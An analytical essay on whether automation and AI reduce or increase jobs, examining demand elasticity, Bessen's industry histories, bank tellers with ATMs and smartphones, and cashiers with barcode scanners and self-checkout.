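Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that the AI ratings are hard to validate. They leave out new tasks and the pace of adoption, and their main model excludes the direct replacement of workers by machines, so the employment growth in the example is not a forecast. Regulations can also stop nurse practitioners from making diagnoses they are now able to make with AI.

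### The assumption that demand is elastic

Both expertise models assume that demand is elastic, so that when an occupation's output becomes 1% cheaper, customers buy more than 1% more of it. Under this assumption, automation can't shrink an occupation by producing more than customers want, so the fall in the number of accounting clerks must come from a shortage of people with enough expertise. In a footnote, Autor and Thompson concede a plausible alternative, which is that clerks may have become so productive that firms already had all the bookkeeping they needed.

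Weaker demand should have reduced clerks' pay, but the 39% rise doesn't rule it out, because average pay also rises when the less skilled clerks lose their jobs, even if nobody else gets a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from changes in what the same workers earn, across all the occupations they studied, but their data weren't precise enough.

The first evidence from generative AI supports the prediction about pay more than the one about employment. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared job postings in 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks, and wages rose where AI took over the routine, less skilled parts of the job. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) finds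 that jobs are thriving where AI does the basic work and falling behind where it does the complex work. If falling behind includes hiring, this contradicts the framework, which predicts that jobs that lose their complex work will attract more people.

Junior software developers are a more specific test. Autor and Thompson argue that writing basic code is an inexpert task for senior engineers but the main expert task of junior ones. They therefore expect AI to lower entry-level pay and perhaps to increase employment, as people without deep technical skills enter the field. But in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) estimate that US vacancies for junior developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. A fall in vacancies doesn't necessarily mean a fall in employment, and employers may still be adjusting.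 Even if AI lets many more people do junior work, though, employers who can't sell more software have little reason to hire them.

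## How demand for the output changes the number of jobs

Premise 6 is that customers buy the same amount of an occupation's output however cheap it becomes. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten a day and the public still wants only ten in total, the firm lets nine workers go. If people buy far more calculators at the lower price, the firm may hire instead. People who expect AI to create jobs often have the second case in mind and call it Jevons' paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal.

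### The employment formula

Employment in an occupation is the amount of output sold multiplied by the labour time per unit. Automation cuts the labour time, but it can also raise sales by lowering the price. The net effect depends on three numbers:

- s is the share of labour time per unit that automation removes.
- λ (lambda) is labour's share of the cost of a unit before automation.
- ε (epsilon) is the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity sold when the price falls by 1%.

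Assume that wages stay the same, the machines cost nothing to run and firms pass on the whole saving to customers. The price then falls by a fraction λs. If ε is the same at every price, customers buy (1 − λs)^(−ε) times as much as before, and

new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s) × (1 − λs)^(−ε)

Premise 6 is the special case in which ε is zero and employment falls by exactly s. The exposure score differs from s because it counts tasks that software only speeds up as well as tasks it does unattended.

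The table shows what happens to 100 jobs when automation halves the labour time per unit (s = 0.5).

| Labour's share of cost (λ) | Fall in price | Jobs if ε = 0.5 | Jobs if ε = 1 | Jobs if ε = 1.5 | Elasticity at which jobs stay at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71 | 100 | 141 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 58 | 67 | 77 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 53 | 57 | 61 | 5.2 |

Elastic demand, with ε above 1, is enough to prevent job losses only in the top row, where labour is the whole cost, though popular accounts often treat it as enough in every case. If labour is half the cost, halving the labour time lowers the price by only a quarter, and an elasticity of 1.5 still leaves 23% fewer jobs.

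A share of about half is realistic for the economy as a whole. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites BLS figures that put labour's share of output in US nonfarm businesses at 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026. But that figure covers all workers and leaves out the materials that firms buy from each other, so one occupation's share of a firm's costs is usually much smaller. If a restaurant spends 2% of its costs on a bookkeeping clerk, halving the clerk's hours makes a meal 1% cheaper, and the elasticity of demand for meals would have to be about 69 to restore the lost hours. The clerk's job depends much more on whether the owner wants additional bookkeeping, such as monthly reports instead of yearly ones. A practice that sells bookkeeping to other firms is closer to the top row.

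The elasticity needed to maintain employment also rises as automation goes further. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 2.4, removing 20% of the labour time raises employment by 3%, removing half leaves it unchanged, and removing 90% cuts it by 58%. Labour time per unit can fall almost to zero, but the price can't fall by more than half, because the other costs remain. Steele and Cruz similarly argue that Jevons' paradox raises demand for workers only if demand for the output is price-elastic and technology can't easily replace the workers.

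A simulation also suggests that a demand elasticity somewhat above 1 is too low to prevent large job losses. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI workers competing with people for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and about 60% of the lost jobs come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rises by less than one point, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case. The figures depend on how the simulated firms behave, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a real economy.

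### Cotton, steel and cars

Employment in the US cotton, steel and car industries grew for decades while output per worker rose quickly, then fell while output per worker kept rising. James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) attributes both phases to a falling elasticity of demand.

He assembled figures starting in the early nineteenth century for cotton, 1860 for steel and 1910 for cars. He measured output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel and numbers of vehicles, added net imports and divided by population to get consumption per person. He then estimated how consumption responded as output per hour of labour rose.

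| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% a year |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% a year |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% a year |

In Bessen's model, employment grows at ε − 1 times the growth rate of output per hour, where ε is the elasticity of demand, if population, income, trade and working hours do not change. If output per hour grows by 2.9% a year, jobs in cotton grow by 3.3% a year at the industry's early elasticity and shrink by 2.8% a year at its late one. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour.

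Production jobs in cotton and synthetic weaving fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and those in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. In Bessen's model, which leaves out foreign trade, rising productivity without enough new demand accounts for 71% of the actual job losses since 1950 in textiles and 80% in steel. It explains only 35% of the textile losses after 1995, when clothing production moved abroad and demand for American cloth fell as a result.

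### Saturation

In Bessen's explanation, people have many possible uses for a product and value some more than others. When it is expensive, they buy it only for the most valuable uses, so a price cut leads them to buy it for many more. Once it is cheap, they have already met most of their needs. *Automation and jobs*, a shorter column by Bessen, reports that the average adult had one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century. By the mid-twentieth century, most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth no longer led them to buy much more.

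The same thing could happen to bookkeeping. In a hypothetical town with 100 small firms, one firm would pay up to $1 a month to have its books done, another up to $2, and so on up to $100. The only cost of providing the service is labour, at $20 an hour.

| Hours per set of books | Price | Firms that buy | Total hours of work | Elasticity at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $80 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
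| 2.5 | $50 | 50 | 125 | 1 |
| 1 | $20 | 80 | 80 | 0.25 |

As software cuts the time from four hours to two and a half, employment rises by 56%. A further cut, to one hour, returns employment to its starting level. The software and the tasks are the same in both phases, so the exposure score would be the same for both. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first phase would predict more hiring in the second, when workers are laid off.

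Bessen shows that the elasticity of demand is high at high prices and low at low ones for several common distributions of value, including the bell curve. The version he fitted to the three industries explains over 98% of the variation in consumption. But he fitted it to each industry's whole history, so the close fit doesn't show that anyone in 1900 could have predicted when textile jobs would peak. He also calls the elasticities "very rough". Incomes rose along with productivity, and his main estimates treat a 1% rise in wages like a 1% fall in price. Bessen defends the emphasis on prices by noting that they changed far more than incomes. From 1810 to 2011, income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton rose over 800-fold and prices fell by about the same factor.

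### Why Bessen's threshold is 1

In Bessen's model, jobs grow whenever the elasticity of demand is above 1. This threshold holds even when labour is not the only cost, as long as prices relative to wages fall in proportion to labour time per unit. Bessen found a correlation of 0.98 between the two in textiles. The relationship was equally close in steel until 1974, when energy and materials became more expensive.

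That pattern fits technologies that lower other costs along with labour, so that labour's share of the price stays about the same. Software that saves a clerk's time doesn't lower the office rent. In the second row of the first table, labour's share of cost falls from a half to a third, and the elasticity needed to keep the jobs is 2.4. If AI mostly saves labour time, a threshold of 1 is too low. When other costs stay the same, the amount of automation also affects whether jobs grow or shrink, whereas Bessen concludes that the elasticity decides this and the rate of productivity growth sets the pace.

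Bessen tested his theory on computers by comparing employment growth in 227 industries between 1984 and 2007. He expected computers to hurt employment more in manufacturing, where two centuries of falling prices should have left demand closer to saturation. At average levels of computer use, they were associated with a loss of about 3% of jobs a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1% a year elsewhere. This contrast is less secure than it looks. When he allowed for fixed differences between industries, the estimate for other industries also turned negative, though less so than the one for manufacturing. When he used how sedentary an industry's jobs were to predict its computer use, the gap between the two sectors was no longer statistically significant. He also inferred the difference in elasticity from history rather than measuring it in these industries.

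### Savings that don't reach customers

The formula assumes that firms pass on every dollar they save to customers. A firm with few competitors may keep part of the saving as profit, and the company that sells the software will charge for it. If customers receive half of the saving, the price falls as much as it would if labour's share of cost were half as large. A firm whose costs are all labour moves from the first row of the table to the second, and one with λ at 0.5 moves from the second to the third. In the third row, an elasticity of 1.5 leaves 61 jobs out of 100.

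Higher pay for the remaining workers also limits the fall in price. If automation halves the clerk's time per unit but the clerk's hourly wage rises by 20%, labour cost per unit falls by 40% instead of 50%.

Profits that firms keep can still create demand elsewhere, since shareholders spend some of them, though probably not on bookkeeping. The effect may be small. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* estimates that an extra dollar of AI profits reflected in share values raises consumption by about 1.6 cents.

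Firms may also use savings to offer more instead of charging less, as US banks did when cash machines made branches cheaper to run.

### Better output at the same price

Automation can raise demand by improving the product. Early steel rails cost much more than iron ones, but railways bought them for many uses because they lasted much longer. Steel became cheaper than iron only in 1883. Price elasticity can't explain that shift, because customers were buying more at a higher price.

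In the second row of the table, with ε at 1.5, demand would have to grow by a further 30% at any given price to restore the lost jobs. A bookkeeping firm might achieve that growth if AI let it warn clients about cash shortages as well as record their payments. But if the clerks use the time saved to do better work, as in the focus effect, labour time per unit falls by less than the software alone would allow, so s is smaller.

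Better quality can also reduce the quantity sold, since railways replace longer-lasting rails less often. Bessen avoids this problem by counting yards, tons and vehicles without adjusting for quality, so a 2007 car counts the same as a 1910 one. This method is consistent, but it means his elasticities partly reflect better products as well as lower prices.

More recently, the number of paralegals rose while the market boomed for software that searches documents for lawsuits, as Bessen notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). Cheaper searches may have led lawyers to search more. But the volume of email and other electronic records was also growing, which would have created work for paralegals even without the software.

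### Estimating the elasticity in advance

Studies usually estimate the elasticity of demand from modest changes around the current price. Forecasting AI's effect on jobs may require knowing how demand would respond if the price halved, and nobody has observed that part of the demand curve. Cotton's elasticity fell from 2.13 to 0.02, so an early estimate would have greatly overstated how much later price cuts raised demand.

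New uses are even harder to foresee. Jules Dupuit, a French engineer, pointed out in 1844 that cheaper stone would sell to people who had been building in brick or wood, or who wanted to pave a road, as well as to people who already used it. Bessen writes that past predictions of technological unemployment "reliably failed to anticipate" major new applications. He thinks the next ten or twenty years are easier to predict if AI does the same things as earlier software, because elasticities tend to change slowly. After that, he expects that demand for services where it is elastic today, perhaps including finance and health, could become saturated, as demand for cloth did.

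Rising incomes complicate the estimate further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that richer households don't necessarily want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care. Health care sales could therefore grow even if prices stayed the same, and a researcher who ignored incomes would attribute the growth to whatever technology hospitals had adopted.

Evidence from individual firms can also mislead, because a firm that automates and cuts its price takes customers from its rivals. Its sales rise by more than the industry's would if every firm did the same. The growth that Hampole and colleagues found among firms that adopted AI therefore does not measure how much more the public would buy. Bessen's column lists one study in which firms that installed robots increased employment, two that found robots had no effect on employment and one that found a negative effect. Customers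 moving between firms could explain part of that disagreement.

OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone "too blunt" and adds demand elasticity and the need for human involvement. These additions are sensible, but they make the forecast depend on an elasticity that is often little more than a guess. With s and λ both at 0.5, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 3 changes the forecast from 42% fewer jobs to 19% more.

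## Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the best-known case of demand making up for automation. Cash machines (ATMs) took over much of their work from the 1970s onwards, yet the United States had about twice as many tellers in 2010 as in 1970. Economists and politicians often cite this growth as a reason not to fear automation, although the number of tellers has fallen by 44% since 2007 and the usual explanation of the growth has gaps.

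### What the machines took over

Before cash machines, customers had to see a teller to withdraw money, ask for a balance or move money between accounts, according to the Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology*. Tellers also took deposits, cashed cheques after confirming that the account held enough money, sold money orders, and counted their cash drawers at the start and end of each shift. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* still lists most of these duties.

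The first American cash machine appeared in 1969, and the country had about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Customers were wary at first. During Citibank's $50 million push in 1977, most customers at one branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller, according to the blogger David Oks in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). Banks had good reason to persist because a transaction cost them 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter.

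Cash machines mainly did one task, dispensing cash. Withdrawals made up 77% of ATM transactions in 1975 and 86% in 1991, while deposits fell from 20% to 10%, according to American Banker's *ATM deposits decline*. Tellers' share of all bank transactions fell from 85% in 1980 to 60% in 1990, by a consultancy's estimate in American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage*. If the total number of transactions had stayed constant, tellers would have handled 29% fewer, but a 42% rise in the total would have kept their number unchanged. The total did grow, and ATM transactions alone rose from 3.5 billion in 1985 to 10 billion in 1995, according to Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* Many of these were probably small withdrawals that nobody would have queued for.

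### Bessen's account

Bessen (2015) gives the standard explanation in *Toil and Technology*. He writes that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to win market share, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The tasks left to tellers also became more valuable, because a teller who knew the customers could sell them loans and other profitable services. As a result, the number of teller jobs did not fall.

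Bessen's figures imply that urban branches employed 7% fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, because the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 while the number of branches grew by 43% (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). With 35% less teller time per branch, the number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to keep the same number of jobs. Oks gives the starting figure as 21 tellers per branch, which makes the fall in total tellers about 11%. Cheaper branches therefore can't explain growth in the number of tellers, even if cash machines were responsible for every new branch.

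The article gives no source for the figures of 20 and 13, and they look high for a typical branch. *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking* (Radecki, 1997) assumed 12 full-time-equivalent employees at a conventional branch, including non-tellers. A *Fortune* article quoted in *Banking sector business model* (2004) counted 58,000 branches and 484,000 tellers nationally in 1985, and nearly 75,000 branches and 539,000 tellers about two decades later. On these figures, tellers per branch fell by 14%, from 8.3 to 7.2, while the number of branches rose by 29% and the number of tellers by 11%. Bessen's numbers may be right for large city branches, but they are too high for the country as a whole.

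### Counting tellers

No single source covers the whole period, so the table combines the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* for 1970, *Fortune* for 1985, the American Bankers Association for 1995, and the BLS survey of employers for 2002 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*), May 2004, May 2007 and May 2011. The last two rows come from the latest BLS projections.

| Year | Tellers in the United States |
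|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 |
| 1985 | 484,000 |
| 1995 | 443,000 |
| 2002 | 526,750 |
| 2004 | 552,860 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2011 | 544,150 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

Much of the growth in teller jobs came before cash machines were common. The number of tellers rose by more than 180,000 between 1970 and 1985, and in 1975 the country had only 31 machines per million people. The BLS's *Monthly Labor Review* attributed the growth in 1982 to suburban expansion and new branches, according to Bankrate.

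The number of tellers then fell while the use of cash machines grew fastest. The American Bankers Association counted 12% fewer tellers in 1995 than ten years earlier. Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that banking employment dropped by more than 6% between 1989 and 1996. He ruled out weak demand because bank assets were growing, and he estimated that acquisitions cut jobs by only 1% to 2%, so he attributed the decline to technology. Morisi (1996) was more cautious. She blamed bank failures and mergers and added that ATMs "may have contributed". Eighteen years after Craig, Bessen used the same machines to show that automation need not eliminate jobs, and each conclusion fitted the years its author studied.

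Teller counts are also uncertain because the job changed. In the mid-1990s, banks were moving towards part-time tellers who worked only at busy hours, so headcount could stay steady while total hours fell. Some banks also stopped using the title "teller". According to American Banker, Bank of Boston called its tellers "service associates" and KeyCorp called them "branch associates". A survey may have classified some of them under another occupation.

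Survey estimates of teller employment since 2000 also differ. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) converted tellers' hours from census data into full-time jobs and found growth of 2% a year since 2000. But the household survey behind FRED's *Employed full time* counted 274,000 full-time tellers in 2000 and 264,000 in 2015.

### Why banks opened more branches

The US population grew by about a fifth between 1988 and 2004, so banks would have needed about 20% more branches to keep the same number per person. That is nearly half of the 43% increase in branches that Bessen reports. If population growth explains that part, cheaper branches and all other factors together explain only a 19% rise in branches per person. Urban tellers per person fell by about 22%.

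Deregulation may account for much of the rest. In 1980, Congress began phasing out limits on the interest banks could pay depositors, and Morisi describes the fierce competition for depositors that followed. Governments also lifted restrictions on where banks could open branches. The economist David Autor, in a retelling of Bessen's story quoted by Oks, adds that this deregulation encouraged the growth in branches.

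Deregulation could also explain why branches had fewer tellers. Suppose the law allows a bank only ten branches in a city, and it employs 20 tellers in each. When the limit is lifted, the bank expands to 15 branches with 13 tellers each. Without installing any cash machines, it now has 195 tellers instead of 200, which is close to what Bessen describes. Banks were also opening small branches inside supermarkets, which needed six employees instead of 12, according to Radecki. Industry analysts expected 4,000 of these among 50,000 commercial bank branches. Some of the fall in tellers per branch therefore probably reflects smaller branches rather than machines.

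Britain gives a reason to doubt that cheaper branches were the main cause. British banks had cash machines too, but according to *Trends in Banking 2017 and onwards* (2017), the number of bank and building society branches fell from 20,583 in 1988 to 11,026 in 2000. A change in what the table counts could explain part of the drop. Still, if cash machines had given banks a strong enough reason to open branches, British banks probably would not have closed thousands of them. They were merging and cutting costs, and a bank can also keep the savings from cheaper branches as profit.

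A convincing test would compare banks or cities that installed cash machines early with similar ones that installed them late. Bessen's article compares national figures over time, so it can't separate the effect of the machines from that of deregulation or population growth. Craig's conclusion about technology is also indirect, because he reached it by ruling out other causes. For *It's Not Just the ATMs* (2001), Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues interviewed staff at two American banks between 1997 and 1999. The banks followed different strategies when they introduced new technology and reorganised their lower-skilled jobs, and the effects on tellers differed. Two banks are too few to estimate the average effect, but the difference between them suggests that the effect on tellers depended on managers' choices as well as on the machines.

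### Selling and pay

Good evidence supports Bessen's claim that tellers' work shifted towards selling. In the mid-1990s, KeyCorp was training tellers at all 1,300 of its branches to sell, and Bank of Boston trained some to open accounts as well as handle cash. Tellers earned fees for referring customers to brokers and loan officers.

It is less clear that this made tellers more valuable to their employers. American Banker reported a survey of more than 700 banks in which head tellers' base salaries rose 17.6% between 1989 and 1995, and junior full-time tellers' rose 18.8%. Consumer prices rose about 23% over those years, so tellers' real pay fell, even with sales incentives. A bank that badly wanted good salespeople at the counter would probably have had to pay them more.

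Tellers' pay improved after employment started to fall. Their median annual pay rose 88%, from $22,920 in May 2007 to $43,030 in May 2025, while prices rose by about 55%. This fits Autor and Thompson's finding that pay tends to rise and employment to fall as an occupation's average expertise goes up. The median would also have risen if the lowest-paid tellers left first.

### Smartphones and the empty branch

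Oks accepts that cash machines did not reduce the number of tellers and argues that smartphones did. Cash machines took over some of the teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch, where the bank could sell them products. With a banking app, customers can check balances, move money and deposit cheques without a visit, and they need less cash because they can pay by card or phone. Once customers stop visiting, a bank has little reason to keep the branch or its staff.

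Closing a branch differs from automating a task within a job. It eliminates the tasks an app can do and also those no app does, such as counting a teller's cash drawer at the end of a shift.

Oks's main evidence is timing. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, when there were 342,000 full-time tellers. There were still 332,000 in 2010, so the financial crisis had done little damage to teller employment. The number then fell to 164,000 by 2022, although banks had long since recovered. KCUR (2014) reported that branches were seeing less traffic than they had in decades as mobile and online banking took off.

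The financial crisis is harder to dismiss as a cause of teller job losses when part-time tellers are included. The BLS survey of employers shows 64,000 fewer tellers in May 2011 than in May 2007, nearly a quarter of all the teller jobs lost by 2025. Mobile banking was still new, so the recession probably explains much of that early loss, but it can't explain why the decline continued for another decade. The pandemic sped up the decline, and the number of full-time tellers fell by 28% between 2019 and 2021. It has risen since 2023, from 163,000 to 183,000, though these figures come from a household survey, which is noisy for such a small occupation.

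Mergers are a weaker explanation for the timing. The number of banks fell by nearly 50% between 2000 and 2020, which covers both the last years of growth in teller jobs and the first decade of decline. Buyers mostly kept the branches they acquired and closed those that overlapped with their own, according to ABA Banking Journal (2021). Mergers may still have made it easier to close branches once customers stopped visiting them. Oks also cites Bank of America, which cut its staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. But it had bought the mortgage lender Countrywide and the investment bank Merrill Lynch during the financial crisis, so many of those cuts may have been unrelated to phones.

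The bigger difficulty for Oks is that teller numbers fell before branch numbers did. According to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, the country had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. Over the same decade, the number of full-time tellers fell by 39%, from 342,000 to 209,000. Mobile banking therefore probably first led banks to employ fewer tellers in the branches that stayed open.

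Adams and Sherlund's *Where's the Branch?* found that the number of branches later fell, dropping 19% between 2014 and 2024. The number of full-time tellers fell by 36%, from 271,000 to 173,000, based on three-year averages around those dates to smooth the survey data. The average branch therefore had about 21% fewer full-time tellers (0.64 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.79), so closures and thinner staffing contributed about equally to the decline.

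The average distance to the nearest branch rose by no more than 0.28 miles in any area. Banks mostly closed branches that had another one nearby, and some of these had probably opened during the expansion that supported teller employment until 2007. Closures were also concentrated in well-off urban areas. Oks sees this as a sign that early users of digital banking led the move away from branches, but these areas also had the most branches to spare.

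Online banking had existed since the 1990s without emptying the branches. Phones probably made more difference partly because customers could use them to deposit cheques. The Check 21 Act, which Congress passed in 2003, helped banks to process images instead of paper, as the bank in *Upstairs, Downstairs* had begun to do internally. A phone with a camera let customers supply the image themselves. Bessen would call this self-service rather than automation because part of the work moves to the customer, as it does at an airline check-in kiosk, but the effect on the teller is the same.

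The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects both routes to job loss to continue. It projects 13% fewer tellers in 2035 than in 2025, because mobile deposits will reduce visits and video kiosks will let one teller serve customers at several branches. That is about 1.4% fewer a year, compared with 3.3% a year between 2011 and 2025. The bureau still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who leave.

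### What a score would have predicted

An exposure score for tellers in 1975 would have been very high. Autor and Thompson classified every task on the tellers' 1977 list as routine. *The New York Times* had reported in 1973 that ATMs might replace up to 75% of tellers, according to MX's *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will*. A 75% cut from 300,000 tellers would have left 75,000, but there were 484,000 by 1985. The forecast assumed that customers would use the machines for everything the machines could do and make no more transactions than before, and that banks would open no more branches.

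There were still more bank tellers in 2025 (339,200) than in 1970 (just under 300,000). Vice President J. D. Vance said so in an interview, and Oks called the claim wrong, but the figures support Vance. The counts come from different surveys, though, and the whole US workforce has grown far more than the number of tellers.

A score made in 2005 would have matched later job losses better. The bureau's current page lists eight typical duties, which are close enough to the job in 2005 for a rough calculation. A website or phone can answer questions about an account, order cards and cheques, and record transactions. It can accept cheques but not cash, so taking payments counts as half a duty. It can't count the drawer at the start or end of a shift, exchange foreign currency or hand over a money order. The score is therefore 3.5 out of 8, or 44%, which is close to the 39% fall in the number of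 tellers between 2004 and 2025.

The match is partly luck, since stricter or more generous ratings of the same duties would give scores between 31% and 50%. The score also has no time frame. In the mid-1990s, the consultancy Towers Perrin expected tellers to handle only 10% of transactions by 2000, and Radecki calculated that replacing traditional branches with fewer and smaller ones, supported by phone centres, could halve employment in retail banking. Both recognised that customers might stop needing branches, but the number of tellers then rose for about a decade. A forecaster in 2005 who remembered those predictions, and the one from 1973, would have had good reason to ignore the 44%.

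The average also combines two very different outcomes. Branches that closed lost all their teller jobs, including the half of the work that scored zero, while branches that stayed open lost about a fifth of their full-time jobs between 2014 and 2024. To forecast the total, a bank analyst in 2005 needed to know how many branches would close. That depended on how often customers would still visit and how many branches their bank had within a few streets of each other, neither of which is on a teller's task list.

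## Cashiers, barcode scanners and self-checkout

Barcode scanners and self-checkout machines both changed how shops add up a customer's purchases. A scanner helps the cashier do this task, but at a self-checkout the customer does it, and one employee watches several customers at once. The United States had 3,106,300 cashiers in 2025, about nine times as many as bank tellers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*.

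### What scanners took over

Before scanners, grocery staff put a price on every can and packet, and the cashier keyed each price into the register. With a scanner, the cashier passes the barcode over a reader and a computer looks up the price, so the store can show prices only on the shelf. The cashier still handles every item, takes the payment, bags the shopping and deals with customers who think a price is wrong.

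Data & Society's *AI in Context* (2019), a study of new technology on farms and in grocery stores, points out that a scanner was not necessarily faster than an experienced cashier with a good memory. But cashiers no longer needed to know prices, which narrowed the gap between beginners and veterans, and managers could count each cashier's scans per hour. Scanners therefore removed some of the job's expertise as well as some of its work.

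In *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, Emek Basker (2012) measured how much labour scanners saved by matching data on their installation to store-level records from the 1972, 1977 and 1982 Censuses of Retail Trade, which span the technology's arrival. In the first few years, scanners raised a store's labour productivity by about 4.5% on average, and by more in stores that sold more packaged goods, which carry barcodes. A store with the same sales and wages could therefore cut its hours and payroll by about 4.3% (1 ÷ 1.045 = 0.957). If it used 1,000 hours of labour a week, it would save 43, or roughly one full-time job.

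The saving is small partly because it is measured against the whole store's labour. Suppose cashiers work a third of a store's hours and spend half their time entering prices. Price entry then takes 17% of the store's labour, and a scanner that saved a quarter of that time would account for the whole gain. A forecaster who assumed the scanner would do all the price entry would have predicted a saving four times as large. Some of the measured gain probably came from outside the cashier's job, since staff no longer had to put a price on each item.

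Short-run gains were also small compared with the fixed cost of the equipment, and only 10% of US food stores had scanners by 1984. Basker (2015), in *Change at the Checkout*, estimated from city-level price data that scanners cut grocery prices by at least 1.4% in their first decade. Stores contributed more to the price cuts if they adopted scanners early or faced fewer state restrictions on the other changes that scanners made possible. For example, a store that must keep a price sticker on every item still has to pay somebody to do it.

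Lower grocery prices probably didn't raise sales enough to offset the labour that scanners saved. The average store with scanners needed 4.5% more sales to keep its labour hours unchanged. A 1.4% price cut would achieve that only if the demand elasticity were around 3.1, and demand for food as a whole is much less elastic. The United States still had 3,555,500 cashiers in 2016, four decades after scanners arrived, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reproduced in *Job Outlook for Cashiers*. We can't tell from that total how many cashiers shops would have employed without scanners. Population growth, more shops and longer opening hours probably did more than lower prices to sustain the occupation.

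Barcodes may have created jobs at manufacturers and wholesalers. In *Upstream, Downstream*, Basker and Simcoe (2017) compared firms in these sectors that adopted barcodes with similar firms that did not. Employment and trademark registrations rose at the adopters. Firms about to launch new products had more reason to adopt barcodes, so barcodes may not have caused all of this growth. If barcodes caused some of it, the new jobs were mostly in occupations that an exposure score for cashiers doesn't cover.

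### From the cashier to the customer

Kroger, a supermarket chain, installed the first self-checkout machines in its Atlanta stores in 1986. The machines' scanners are much like the cashier's, so the important change is that customers do the scanning.

| Task | Staffed till without a scanner | Staffed till with a scanner | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the price | Cashier keys it in | Cashier scans the item | Customer scans the item |
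| Take payment | Cashier | Cashier | Customer and machine |
| Bag the shopping | Cashier | Cashier | Customer |
| Check the age of someone buying alcohol | Cashier | Cashier | Attendant |
| Correct mistakes and answer questions | Cashier | Cashier | Attendant, for several customers at once |
| Make sure that customers pay for everything | Cashier, while keying | Cashier, while scanning | Attendant, with scales, cameras or gates |

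In *Customer-Employee Substitution*, a paper on petrol stations, Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) explain why firms use customers in this way. Some tasks are hard to automate because they need someone present who can see, handle things and adapt. The customer, who is certain to be there, can do these tasks instead of an employee. They argue that automation reduces the amount of labour, whereas this arrangement replaces labour that statisticians can observe with labour they can't.

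The last two rows of the table describe work that changed when customers took over the scanning. A cashier who scans every item hardly has to watch for unpaid goods, because scanning is itself the check. When customers scan, somebody has to check them. Separating these tasks cost little enough that many shops did it, but it created a supervising job.

For *AI in Context*, Mateescu and Elish interviewed cashiers, attendants and managers at grocery stores around Los Angeles. One cashier with 24 years' experience said that overseeing six machines stretched her to the limit. Shoppers who got stuck often froze instead of asking for help, so she had to watch their body language. Managers wanted their most experienced cashiers on the machines, partly because an inattentive attendant would let unpaid goods leave the store. Another cashier had taught himself to unjam the cash dispensers, although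 this was not in his job description.

These interviews came from one region before the pandemic, and the researchers reached workers with help from a union local. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024) describe similar problems in *Pseudo-Automation*. They found that self-checkout could set cashiers and customers against each other, and that cashiers responded by blaming the machine or being excessively helpful. An exposure score would have trouble capturing the work of handling this conflict, because that work exists only where the machines do and wouldn't be on an older task list.

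### Fewer staff than the work needs

The managers in Los Angeles said that self-checkout freed cashiers for other work in the store. Cashiers said that it let the company cut hours, and some believed that managers deliberately left tills unstaffed so that queues would drive customers to the machines. One store was trying to get 30% of shoppers to use them. In Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self checkout*, a retail manager said that self-checkout had "eliminated four jobs" at their own store.

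A larger survey gives some support to the cashiers. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) used answers from more than 14,000 hourly workers at 135 of the largest US service firms. Among workers in stores with self-checkout, 61% said their store always or often had too few staff to get all the work done, compared with 52% in stores without it. The gap remained after adjusting for workers' characteristics, pay and schedules. In stores that were always understaffed, 25% of workers said customers often or always bullied them, compared with 11% elsewhere.

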